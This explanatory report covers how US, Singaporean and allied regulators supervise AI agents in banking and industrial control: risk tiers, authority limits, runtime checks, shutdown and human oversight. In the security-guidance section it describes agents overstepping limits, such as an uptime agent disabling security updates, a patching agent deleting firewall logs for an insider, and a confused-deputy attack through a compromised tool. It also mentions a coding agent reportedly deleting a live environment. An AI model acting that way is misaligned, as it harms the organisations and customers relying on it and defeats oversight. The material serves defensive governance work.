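Examiners have long had guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank loses money or treats customers wrongly because it relied on a faulty calculation. The current version, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), replaced guidance from 2011. The three agencies issued it jointly on 17 April 2026, as OCC Bulletin 2026-13 and Federal Reserve SR 26-2.

The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. One example would be a model that estimates how likely a borrower is to default. The bank's developers should test the model before use. Validators should check that the theory behind it is sound and compare its estimates with what borrowers later did. The bank should also monitor the model in use, set clear policies and roles, and scrutinize models it buys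 just as closely. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance excluded generative AI (systems that produce text, code or images) and agentic AI because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank therefore had up-to-date guidance for a model that estimates a borrower's risk of default, but not for an agent that reads the estimate and sends the borrower an offer.

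The definition also leaves out software that follows fixed rules without any statistical or financial theory behind them. For example, a simple program that pays every invoice matching an order is not a model, regardless of how much money it pays out.

Banks' current validation methods would suit agents badly anyway. A model that estimates the risk of loan default normally gives the same estimate for the same borrower until someone changes the model, so a bank can compare 10,000 estimates with what happened to the loans. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), a law firm's summary of the OCC's later work, says that validating an agent once may not be enough because its outputs can vary and its behaviour can change with updates and prompts.

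Agents were still subject to supervision. According to Steptoe, the agencies recognised that a bank's existing risk management should inform its controls on agents, but they did not explain how. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, a column in American Banker, complained that bankers would have to sort out agentic AI for themselves. The agencies said they planned to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including agents.

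### What examiners were asking by October

In the meantime, examiners asked the banks. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story from 13 October, reports that all three agencies were sending written and verbal questions to large, mid-size and smaller banks. They wanted to know:

- what limits a bank places on its AI systems, and what stops an agent from exceeding its authority
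- how the bank monitors and approves an agent's actions, and whether people remain involved in key decisions
- whether the bank can trace and audit what an agent decided
- how the bank would shut an autonomous system down

Other questions concerned Chinese-developed models and the use of agents in cyber defence. The story cites unnamed people, who said regulators were still gathering information and weren't yet telling lenders what to do. The agencies declined to comment.

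Even so, such questions can change what a bank does. A bank that has to describe in writing how it would shut down an agent must first find out whether it can. The consumer lender would have struggled to answer the question about audits, because nobody could reliably match its logs to an applicant's case.

European supervisors asked for some of the same things. According to one source, euro-zone banks had to map their use of AI, including at outside suppliers, and make sure they could switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. Some firms still had significant gaps.

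### Control follows consequence

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners, with Bulletin 2026-54. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the US government's new name for artificial intelligence, and the framework covers ordinary banking software as well as the most advanced models. The OCC says it prepared the text with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

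Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), another law firm's analysis, describes the OCC's framework as the first AI-specific framework from a federal bank regulator. The framework covers only institutions the OCC supervises. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors had issued its own AI framework for state-chartered banks in September.

The OCC's main principle is that a bank's controls "could increase with the potential consequences of an SI agent's failure or misuse". The system's technical sophistication matters less. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The principle also covers the invoice-paying program that falls outside the April definition of a model.

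The idea predates the framework. In June 2024 Michael Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, compared AI with electronic trading, where software first gave people information, then assisted them as a "co-pilot" and finally acted for them. ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024) reports his warning that the consequences of weak controls become much more severe at each step, and his advice that banks settle controls and accountability before taking the next one.

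Judging agents by consequence is practical because a bank doesn't first have to estimate how often an agent will go wrong. It can usually work out beforehand what a wrong payment would cost and whether it could recover the money. The disadvantage is that a reliable agent and an unreliable one with the same job start in the same risk class. The bank has to account for reliability later, when it decides how strict the controls in that class should be.

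The principle is also relevant to losses that fall on others. Mayer Brown reads the framework as implying that a bank should weigh harm to customers, counterparties (the other parties to its transactions) and markets, as well as harm to itself. A refund operation that counted only its own $50 of each $200 loss would leave out the other $150, which an examiner may also ask about.

### Six pillars and sixteen components

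The OCC divides an examiner's work into sixteen components, such as privacy, testing and internal audit, and groups them under six pillars. The last column of the table below applies each pillar to a hypothetical agent that pays suppliers.

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | For an agent that pays suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the bank permits | It pays approved invoices and can't edit bank details |
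| Risk | What follows if an action is wrong | Money reaches the wrong account and may not come back |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | A daily cap, and approval for large payments |
| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who answers for it | The head of payments, with alerts to someone on duty |
| Resilience | How the bank contains a failure and keeps working | A tested switch-off and a manual payment run |
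| Assurance | What shows that the controls still work | Regular attempts to exceed the cap, and an audit of the logs |

The purpose pillar deals most directly with granting authority. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists what a bank may document before it deploys an agent and again after a material change: the agent's intended and excluded uses, who or what may call on it, which data and systems it may access, which actions it may take, and when a person must review its work or suspend the agent.

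The OCC suggests defining the limits of an agent's authority in terms that someone can test. "Assists with supplier payments" is too vague to test. If the limit is instead "pays invoices of up to $2,000 to accounts already on file", a tester can submit an invoice for $2,001 and check whether the agent pays it.

Mayer Brown reports that an action outside an agent's approved purpose may count as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. Suppose the accounts-payable agent, which may only prepare payments, pays the right supplier the right amount for a genuine invoice. Nobody has lost anything, but an examiner could still treat the payment as a failure because the next invoice might be false.

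Human oversight must also be meaningful, whether the person is in the loop or on the loop. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that a reviewer may need the expertise, information, time and authority to reject or halt an action. A clerk who had to approve 1,000 payments in an eight-hour day, for example, would have less than 29 seconds for each. The OCC warns against reducing a person's role to "a nominal click", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026).

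An agent can fail even when its software works properly, for example by answering every request on time but paying the wrong people. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* lists the OCC's suggested safeguards against such failures, including rate limits, restricted permissions and circuit breakers that automatically suspend an agent. The OCC's approach to monitoring covers both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, according to Morrison Foerster.

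The bank also has to repair the damage. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that after an AI "misfire" a bank may identify everyone affected, assess each person's harm and have an independent party verify that the repairs are complete. If an AI service agent quoted the wrong fee to 300 customers and 12 complained, refunding only those 12 would not be enough.

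Buying an agent from a supplier doesn't generally shift the bank's responsibility for it. Greenberg Traurig points out that many software companies build their products on another company's AI, so a bank can depend on an AI developer it has no contract with. The supplier may also add AI functions to a product the bank already uses. For these reasons the OCC raises advance notice of changes and the bank's right to restrict or end a supplier's access. Hsu thought most of the responsibility fell on the companies that used AI. He wanted AI companies to take on more of it, and proposed dividing it the way cloud-computing providers and their customers do.

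Crowell & Moring advises banks to assess how they identify customers' agents, establish the scope of the agents' authority, limit their transactions and revoke their access. A bank cannot do most of this if the agent logs in with the customer's password. The firm also reminds banks that US law on electronic transfers limits which rights customers can waive.

### Two agents in four tiers

The OCC's framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. Steptoe lists its seven factors: the consequences of a decision, reversibility, customer or financial impact, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability and provenance. Explainability is whether someone can trace an output to reasons, for example to tell an applicant why the bank refused a loan. Provenance is where the system comes from, such as the bank's own developers or an outside supplier.

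Crowell & Moring set out the tiers as follows, here with some terms put more plainly.

| Tier | Typical profile | The OCC's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts directly; hard or impossible to reverse; high financial or customer impact; partly or fully autonomous | Autonomous payment agent; real-time credit decisions; releasing payments held for suspected fraud; access to financial markets |
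| 2, high | Acts directly or weighs heavily in a decision; human on the loop; moderate to high impact | AI-assisted underwriting; messages to customers that an agent initiates; handling money-laundering alerts; help with changes to internal code or data access |
| 3, moderate | Supports decisions; mandatory human in the loop; limited data sensitivity; reversible | Summarising internal documents for credit memos; agent-assisted research |
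| 4, low | No exposure to customer or financial data; no direct action; fully human-controlled | Internal productivity tools; general coding help; answering employees' questions |

A bank might use an agent to draft credit memos, the documents in which a loan officer sets out the case for a loan. The agent reads the borrower's accounts and the bank's notes and writes a summary, which the officer must check before anyone uses it. This agent most closely matches the document summariser in Tier 3. It cannot qualify for Tier 4 because it sees financial data.

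The same agent could move from Tier 3 to Tier 2 without any change to its software. If it begins to recommend decisions and the credit committee usually follows its recommendations, it is close to the AI-assisted underwriting in Tier 2. The borrower's accounts may also be more sensitive than the "limited" data sensitivity in the Tier 3 profile, which fits an agent that summarises published company reports better than one that reads a family's bank statements.

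An agent that decides which supplier invoices to pay and sends the money belongs in Tier 1. The OCC's first example for that tier is an autonomous payment agent. Such an agent may use much simpler technology than the memo-writing agent, perhaps only comparing invoice and order numbers.

A payment agent that needs a person's approval for each payment is harder to place in a tier. Only Tier 3 requires a human in the loop, but its profile describes decision support with reversible results, and a completed payment may be irreversible. There is a good case for a tier below Tier 1 if the approver has time to examine each payment and the agent's account is technically unable to release payments. If the approver simply confirms whatever appears, the agent is deciding in practice. Crowell & Moring similarly tell banks to ask whether the AI assists an employee or effectively determines the action.

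The accounts-payable agent that is supposed only to prepare payments but can also release them could have the same consequences as a Tier 1 agent. A bank that classified it by the finance director's instruction rather than its permissions would put it in too low a tier. Removing its permission to release payments would lower the risk more reliably than rewriting its description.

The OCC puts general coding help in Tier 4 but help with changes to internal code or data access in Tier 2. Amazon's Kiro reportedly had permissions that let it delete a live environment. A bank agent with the same permissions would act directly and could warrant Tier 1, even if it is described as a "coding assistant". According to Crowell & Moring, New York's financial regulator noted in May 2026 that banks may need extra testing and human oversight of AI-written code before using it.

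Greenberg Traurig note that the OCC prescribes no scoring formula and no fixed set of controls for each tier. Two examiners could therefore disagree about an agent that freezes suspicious accounts. One might stress that staff can unfreeze an account in a minute, the other that a customer whose account is frozen on payday may miss the rent. Because the seven factors have no weights, the outcome depends on the examiner's judgement and on how well the bank can explain its own.

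### "May" and "could"

The OCC wrote nearly all of this in permissive language. Controls "could" increase with consequences, high-risk uses "may warrant" closer oversight, and a bank "may" document an agent's purpose. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, which creates no enforceable standard. Banks also don't need a separate risk appetite for AI, although Morrison Foerster lists one among the things a board may set.

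There are good reasons for this flexibility. Rules written for the agents of November 2026 could be out of date within a year, and the OCC calls the framework a living document that it expects to update. Banks also differ, and a small local bank with one document summariser would waste money on controls designed for a global bank with hundreds of agents. Fixed rules can also produce bad controls. If the OCC required a person to approve every payment, banks might hire people who approve payments without checking them.

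National Law Review describes the approach of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) as technology-neutral supervision. The OCC judges each use of a technology by what it can do and does not restrict a bank merely because the technology is new. Banks must already manage operational, credit and compliance risk, and a wrong payment is an operational loss whether a clerk or an AI agent made it.

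The objection is that the framework sets no minimum that every bank must meet. A bank that runs an autonomous payment agent and has never tested how to switch it off has departed from the framework, but that alone doesn't justify a matter requiring attention. The OCC's rules on guidance, which CustomsMobile reproduces, commit examiners not to issue such findings for "non-compliance" with guidance, though examiners may cite guidance as an example of sound practice.

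The conditions for a formal finding also narrowed on 2 November, two days before the framework came out. According to Crowell & Moring, the OCC and the FDIC now need either an actual violation of banking or banking-related law, not just a possible future one, or an imprudent practice that meets criteria for material financial risk. The examiner would therefore have to show that the untested switch-off puts the bank's finances at material risk. That may be possible for an agent that can send $400 million in an hour, but it would be much harder for one capped at $40,000 a day at a large bank, even though losing $40,000 could ruin a customer.

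Existing law sets some of the minimum requirements. Consumer protection, fair lending, money-laundering and payment rules apply to an agent's actions as they do to an employee's. These rules give banks a reason to be careful, but they do not specify which precautions to take. They mostly concern what happens to customers and transactions, so a bank with weak controls can comply with them until something goes wrong.

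Public criticism has so far targeted neighbouring policies. The American Banker column concerned the April guidance and cites a finding by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies left significant gaps. If supervisors don't set minimum controls, courts and insurers may do so case by case. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, urged the three agencies to reverse changes that curb examiners' enforcement powers. According to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, she argued that the changes would leave banks more vulnerable to cyber threats.

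The objection is strongest for Tier 1 agents. A few minimum conditions for them would hardly depend on the technology: a tested way to stop the agent, a separate identity for it, and logs it can't alter. Examiners were already asking about limits, audit trails and shutdown in October. Supervisors could require satisfactory answers from banks whose agents move money without making the rest of the framework less flexible.

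In practice the framework may affect banks more than its wording suggests. Jones Day expects in *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) that examiners may refer to it in upcoming examinations, and several law firms advise banks to prepare evidence on its themes. Law firms sell that kind of preparation, but the advice is reasonable, because a bank whose examiner has a list of sixteen topics will want something to say about each.

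The FDIC has asked the public how to change its examinations of banks' information technology, and names agentic AI among the technologies behind new threats. FedScoop reports that the agency wants examiners to distinguish unsafe adoption of technology from properly controlled experiments, because banks may need room to test and improve a tool before it enters critical systems. The agency also asks whether its rating system is fair and how it should assess banks' response to AI threats.

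A payment agent shows where the line between a trial and a deployment might fall. If the agent works on copied invoices and has no connection to the payment system, it can fail repeatedly without costing customers anything. Once it has a live connection, the trial is already a deployment, even if the bank still calls it a trial.

### Singapore's approach

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, consulted on guidelines for AI risk management in November 2025. The guidelines covered generative AI and AI agents from the start and would apply to all financial institutions, in proportion to their size and risks.

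Under the proposal, the board and senior management oversee AI risk. The institution identifies where it uses AI, keeps an inventory, and rates each use by its impact, its complexity and how much the institution relies on it. The rating determines how strictly the institution applies controls, including testing, human oversight, monitoring and change management, over the life of the system.

Singapore's criteria of impact and reliance are close to the OCC's consequences and transfer of agency. Singapore puts more emphasis on complexity, since the OCC says that classification may rest on consequences rather than technical sophistication. A payment agent would rate highly under either approach, but a very complex model that drafts memos could rate somewhat higher in Singapore than its consequences alone would justify. The practical difference is probably small, because complex systems are often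 hard to explain and explainability is one of the OCC's seven factors.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency for the digital economy, published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It is voluntary and applies to organisations in any industry. It recommends that an organisation:

- assess the risks beforehand and limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data
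- make people meaningfully accountable, with checkpoints at which a person must approve
- use technical controls throughout the agent's life
- give the people who use the agent the information and training to do so responsibly

MAS's Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime framework concerns agents already in use. A runtime check takes place while the software is running, when the agent is about to act, rather than in a committee review months earlier.

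An invented example shows how such a check fits between a mandate and an escalation. A company gives its agent a mandate to pay registered suppliers up to S$5,000 per invoice and S$50,000 a day until 31 December. The mandate names the finance manager as the person to ask. By Thursday afternoon, the agent has paid out S$47,000 that day and proposes to pay a registered supplier another S$4,200.

Before any money is sent, software outside the agent compares the proposed payment with the mandate. The supplier is on the list, the mandate is still in force, and S$4,200 is below the limit for one invoice. But the payment would bring the day's total to S$51,200, which is over the daily limit, so the software holds it. The agent can't override the hold, even if the invoice is marked urgent.

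The escalation goes to the finance manager with the invoice, the payee's account and the reason for the hold. She can reject the payment, leave it until Friday or approve it once. A single approval should not raise the daily limit, because each exception would then widen the mandate a little. If she doesn't answer, the payment stays on hold. The system records the proposal, the failed check and her decision so an auditor can later see who allowed what.

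These checks would not catch the fraud if someone had changed a supplier's account number in the register on Wednesday. The company could also require approval for the first payment to any changed account.

The Singapore and US documents differ more in legal force than in content. Breaching MAS's guidelines is not an offence and carries no civil penalty, but how well an institution observes them may affect MAS's overall view of its risk. An institution that ignores them can therefore expect supervisory consequences. In the United States, a bank that ignores the OCC's framework faces a formal finding only if the examiner can show a violation or a materially risky practice.

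The OCC's framework is still detailed enough to describe much the same payment. A bank may state an agent's limits in testable terms and distinguish the actions the agent can take alone from those that need "review, approval, abstention, or escalation", in the words Mayer Brown quotes. A US bank could use that passage to set the S$50,000 limit, the hold and the call to the finance manager. An examiner who found none of these controls could ask why, but would need other grounds to require them.

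## Critical infrastructure: joint security guidance and industrial control systems

The OCC's framework could allow an autonomous payment agent if the bank's controls are strict enough. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published six months earlier by the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, is more restrictive. It tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

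The six agencies wrote the guidance for governments, industry and operators of critical infrastructure. It focuses mainly on agents built on large language models, the kind of AI model behind chatbots. One of the six, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, announced the guidance on 1 May (CISA, 2026).

### Five kinds of risk

| Kind of risk | What goes wrong | One of the agencies' examples |
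|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs, or someone steals its identity | A calendar bot can read everyone's meetings |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is weak, for example because the system checks permissions only at start-up | An attacker takes over a support agent's scheduling tool and reaches billing and refunds |
| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in a way nobody wanted, or someone manipulates it | An agent told to maximise uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts |
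| Structural | Faults spread between connected agents and tools | Agents keep handing unclear tasks to one another until the system runs short of resources |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell which decision caused the outcome | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and each log shows only part of the story |

These categories overlap. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that installs security patches has broad permission to change files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the insider isn't in the IT group with those privileges. The agencies class this as a behaviour risk, but the simplest remedy is to remove the agent's permission to delete logs. The uptime agent is harder to fix that way, because managing updates may be part of its job.

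### From a weak tool to an approved payment

The agencies illustrate privilege risk with an agent that approves purchases and writes to suppliers. To avoid delays, the organisation gives it broad access to the financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents gradually come to rely on its outputs and stop checking them.

An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses. Nobody had thought the tool was dangerous, but it lets the attacker use all of the agent's access. With carefully worded requests, the attacker gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments that an ordinary user could not, which makes the agent a confused deputy. No alert goes off and the logs show a trusted agent doing its normal kind of work, so the organisation takes longer to notice.

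Giving the agent its own identity would not have stopped this attack, because the agent did approve the payments. It would help investigators only if the logs also recorded which tool had supplied each request. A person approving the payments might have missed the fraud too. If the attacker had raised the price in a contract from $20,000 to $50,000, an invoice for $50,000 would match it. To catch the change, the approver would need a copy of the contract that the agent can't edit.

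The organisation could have broken the chain more easily at the start by letting the agent read contracts but not change them. The agencies suggest separate roles, such as "Reader" and "Actuator", so that the agent that takes in outside information does not also act on it.

### The agencies' main rules

ASD's ACSC and its partners say that an organisation should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, because an organisation may be able to simplify the task or stop doing it, with less risk.

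Each agent should have its own identity and cryptographic keys, and appear in a register of trusted agents. The system should refuse any agent or key that isn't in the register. The agent should prove its identity again for each privileged action, using credentials that expire when the job is done.

The agencies recommend stricter approval as the stakes rise, with several agents approving actions with moderate stakes and a person also approving those with high stakes. Their examples of actions that warrant human review include resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. The reported deletion of a live environment at AWS would have warranted human review too. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need a person's approval.

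Approval by several agents is the weakest of these rules, because AI checkers can make the same mistakes. In the agencies' structural scenario, agents accept one another's invented outputs as true. A fixed rule, such as a daily spending cap, would often be a more dependable check on a moderate-stakes action.

Agents also may not change their own privileges, because an agent that runs into a blocked action could otherwise give itself permission to take it. If one agent passes access to another, the access needs an expiry time and a record of who granted it.

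The agencies advise organisations to widen an agent's access in phases and use continuous evaluation to decide when to expand it or roll it back. If the agent does something unexpected, the system should restrict its permissions automatically. The agencies set no thresholds, such as how many months without an error would justify the next step. They acknowledge that current evaluation methods can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly capture real conditions. This makes withdrawing access easier to justify than extending it, because one serious unexpected action can be reason enough.

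Later guidance deals with incidents in which an agent goes wrong. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, reports that NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency (NSA) published ten voluntary practices in October. They cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

### Low-risk tasks in mission-critical places

The introduction that limits agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks begins by stating that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence and support "mission-critical capabilities". CISA repeats that statement in its announcement but omits the low-risk limit, so someone who read only the announcement would get a more permissive message.

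The tension partly disappears if the agencies mean low-risk work inside critical organisations. For example, an agent at a power company could summarise suppliers' brochures without endangering the grid. But this reading doesn't explain why the agencies also give rules for approving high-stakes actions, since an organisation that strictly limited agents to low-risk work would rarely need those rules.

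The guidance's conclusion suggests another explanation, that the limit is a starting point and the stricter rules are for organisations that have already gone further. There the agencies advise organisations to begin with clearly defined low-risk tasks and expand gradually. Until standards and evaluation methods mature, they advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. However, the word "only" in the introduction implies a stricter limit, and the agencies don't reconcile the two.

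They don't define "low-risk" either, though they ask organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. A task can become riskier without changing. If engineers start using an agent's summaries of maintenance reports to decide which circuit breaker can wait another year for repair, a mistake in a summary could cause a power cut. The procurement agent became more dangerous in the same way, as other agents came to depend on it.

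An operator could reasonably read "only" as limiting what an agent may do without approval, and treat the high-stakes rules as minimum conditions for everything else. Even so, many existing agents would break the limit. An agent that releases payments is not low-risk and handles sensitive data, and the major US banks already use agents in payments.

### When a mistake moves equipment

Operational technology (OT) means computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps, breakers and turbines. The expected-loss formula applies to a burnt-out pump but is less suitable for an explosion. An organisation can set a risk appetite of $300,000 for wrong refunds, but it can't treat injuries to workers or neighbours as just another cost to subtract from the savings.

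The cost of downtime alone can exceed the labour savings from AI. In a hypothetical factory, suppose an AI system saves two hours of an operator's time a day at $60 an hour, or $43,800 a year. If a bad setting stops production for ten hours at $50,000 an hour, that one stoppage costs $500,000, more than 11 years of savings. The case for AI in such a plant therefore often depends on lower energy use, better product quality or fewer breakdowns.

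Blocking an action is also less safe in a plant than in a bank. A payment held until Monday for approval is usually just late, but a reactor that needs more cooling gets hotter while the command waits. Switching the AI off can also be unsafe, because the valves may stay where it left them. The plant needs a known safe state and something else that can take over control, and it must be able to switch to either in the time available. If a wrong valve setting would make a tank overflow in four minutes, an operator who checks the screen every ten minutes can't be relied on to prevent it.

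Many organisations can't fall back on running the plant by hand for long. The IT Nerd (2026), in an article on OT security, reports a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. The question wasn't specific to AI, but an operator that hands more control to an AI system may let its manual skills decline further.

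### The December 2025 guidance on operational technology

Nine agencies from seven countries addressed these problems in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The agencies sort uses of AI by the Purdue model, a common way of dividing an industrial organisation's computers into levels.

| Level | What it contains | Examples of AI use |
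|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, and devices that act on the physical process | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small trained models that spot anomalies or balance loads |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Early warnings of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | Predicting maintenance needs; advising operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that improve workflows or analyse exported data |

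Models that make numerical predictions typically work at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5. The agencies warn that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions independently. They add that language models can invent plausible but false information and "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for OT.

They would limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and advise particular caution because problems can escalate before operators notice. Where AI updates the control logic itself, they suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to signal when a person should step in. They also want the operator to decide in advance how far the AI's performance can fall before the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control.

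The agencies prefer that data flow one way, with the plant sending measurements to an AI system that has no standing connection back in. An agent on the business network could then report that a bearing is overheating but could not slow the pump. An attacker who took over the agent would get the exported data, which might be valuable, but no route to the equipment.

This kind of route has become more dangerous as attackers adopt their own agents. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that CISA had responded to numerous incidents of this kind by 30 November 2026, some of them at critical infrastructure organisations. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* reports that in October the NSA urged owners of defence-related OT to assume that intruders may already be inside the network and to keep verifying users,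 devices and communications.

CISA and its partners work through the fictional case of an AI system that predicts failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The company wants 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. It also requires false alarms to be rare, which is hard to achieve because failures are rare too. If 5 of 1,000 generators are developing a fault, a system that detects four of them and wrongly flags 2% of the healthy ones will produce about 24 alarms, of which only four are real. Operators who find nothing wrong after five out of six alarms may stop checking carefully.

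In the example, the risk is that the company replaces equipment too early. A missed failure could cost more, especially if the company has cut routine inspections because it trusts the predictions.

Operators also need some control over their suppliers, since vendors now build AI into the equipment they sell. In their voluntary guidance, the agencies advise operators to ask whether a device can work without a constant internet connection and to specify when they may switch off its AI features. The agencies also want staff to keep practising manual skills and to check AI outputs against other evidence, including what they can see, hear and feel.

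The EU AI Act sets binding requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including those intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The provider must manage the system's risks throughout its life, document it, make it suitably accurate and robust, and build in logging and human oversight. The operator must monitor the system, keep its logs and assign competent people to oversee it. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

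A system that monitors water pressure to detect danger would be a safety component. A controller that only saves energy might not be one if separate equipment keeps the plant safe, but that would depend on what happens when the controller fails.

### Cooling data centres and office buildings

AI systems have controlled some industrial equipment for years. The best-known examples are narrow controllers that choose a few numerical settings, not language-model agents.

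In 2016, Google began using a system that recommended settings for cooling its data centres, which staff then applied by hand. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that this cut the energy used by those cooling systems by around 40%. But operators found that applying the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how Google then let the system apply its settings directly.

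Every five minutes, the system reads thousands of sensors and predicts how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. It discards options whose predicted effects are too uncertain or that break the operators' safety limits. It sends the best remaining option to the data centre, where the local control system checks it again against its own limits. If the AI breaks a safety constraint, control automatically switches to a neutral state. Operators can also turn off AI control at any time, and conventional rules take over smoothly. Google replaced human approval of each action with automatic checks that don't depend on the AI's judgement.

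Google deliberately kept the system within a narrower range of conditions than it might have used, and accepted smaller energy savings as a result. Over nine months, the improvement on past performance grew from 12% to around 30%. The 30% is Google's own figure and may not be comparable with the 40% for the earlier system. Google planned to widen the range of conditions as the technology matured.

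In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested a controller on the cooling plants of a university campus and of a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Reinforcement learning trains a system to choose actions that earn a high score, in this case for using little energy. The controller sets 12 values, such as target water temperatures and whether a machine is on or off.

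At each step, it considers about 100,000 combinations that respect fixed limits on the settings. Several neural networks then predict what each combination would do to conditions in the plant. The controller keeps a combination only if

μ + α·σ ≤ u

where μ is the average prediction, σ is how much the networks disagree, α sets how cautious the controller is, and u is the limit. Suppose the water must not exceed 8°C and α is 2. If the networks predict 7.4°C on average with a σ of 0.2, the result is 7.8, and the combination passes. If they predict 7.6°C with a σ of 0.3, the result is 8.2, and the controller discards the combination even though the average prediction is below the limit.

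The controller usually picks the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, again allowing for uncertainty. Occasionally it tries a less certain one to learn, but only from those that passed.

Luo and colleagues can guarantee that settings stay within their limits, because the controller never proposes a value outside them, but they can't guarantee that results will. If a pipe has become partly blocked and the networks don't account for it, the water may get too warm. The building's own management system therefore runs separate safety checks and can change a command before it reaches the equipment.

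A payment agent has the same two kinds of limit. The payment system can block every invoice payment above $2,000, but the rule "pay only genuine invoices" depends on the agent's judgement about each invoice. An organisation that wants a guarantee has to define as much of the agent's authority as it can through limits that the system can enforce.

The controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. These savings are smaller than Google's, but the comparison is stronger because the team alternated daily between the AI and an existing conventional controller. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the evidence as two live field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout. The survey also doesn't count Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, but the safeguards are just as important whether or not it is.

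### Two valves at a Japanese chemical plant

ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, at its Yokkaichi plant. In one distillation column, operators had to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible. ENEOS chose this task for reinforcement learning because conventional automation had not been able to do it, and left alone the controls that already worked well, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

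Yokogawa, a supplier of industrial control systems, trained its AI on a simulation built from the plant's data. Engineers checked its behaviour and sent it back for more training if they couldn't explain what it did or the energy benefit was unclear. For the next six months, the AI only made recommendations, and operators typed the ones they accepted into the control system. At one round of adjustments every 15 minutes, they would have had more than 17,000 recommendations to judge.

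The AI began controlling the valves directly only after this. It ran for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without an operator taking over or the product falling below specification. Yokogawa (2023) announced the AI's formal adoption after about a year of tests, during which outside temperatures varied by about 40°C. The companies report that the AI used 40% less steam to maintain the liquid level than manual control did, with correspondingly lower carbon dioxide emissions. The 40% does not refer to the plant's total steam use.

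"The AI model was never the only safety barrier," said Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials. The AI works within rule-based limits. The plant's existing alarms stay active, as do its interlocks, which block or stop an operation when conditions become unsafe. Operators can stop the AI and return to conventional control.

Plant staff needed time to get used to the AI. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, they recall that operators phoned several times during the 35-day test to ask whether they could stop it, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. This strange behaviour turned out to be useful, and the operators could safely let the AI continue because the limits and interlocks worked whether or not they understood each move.

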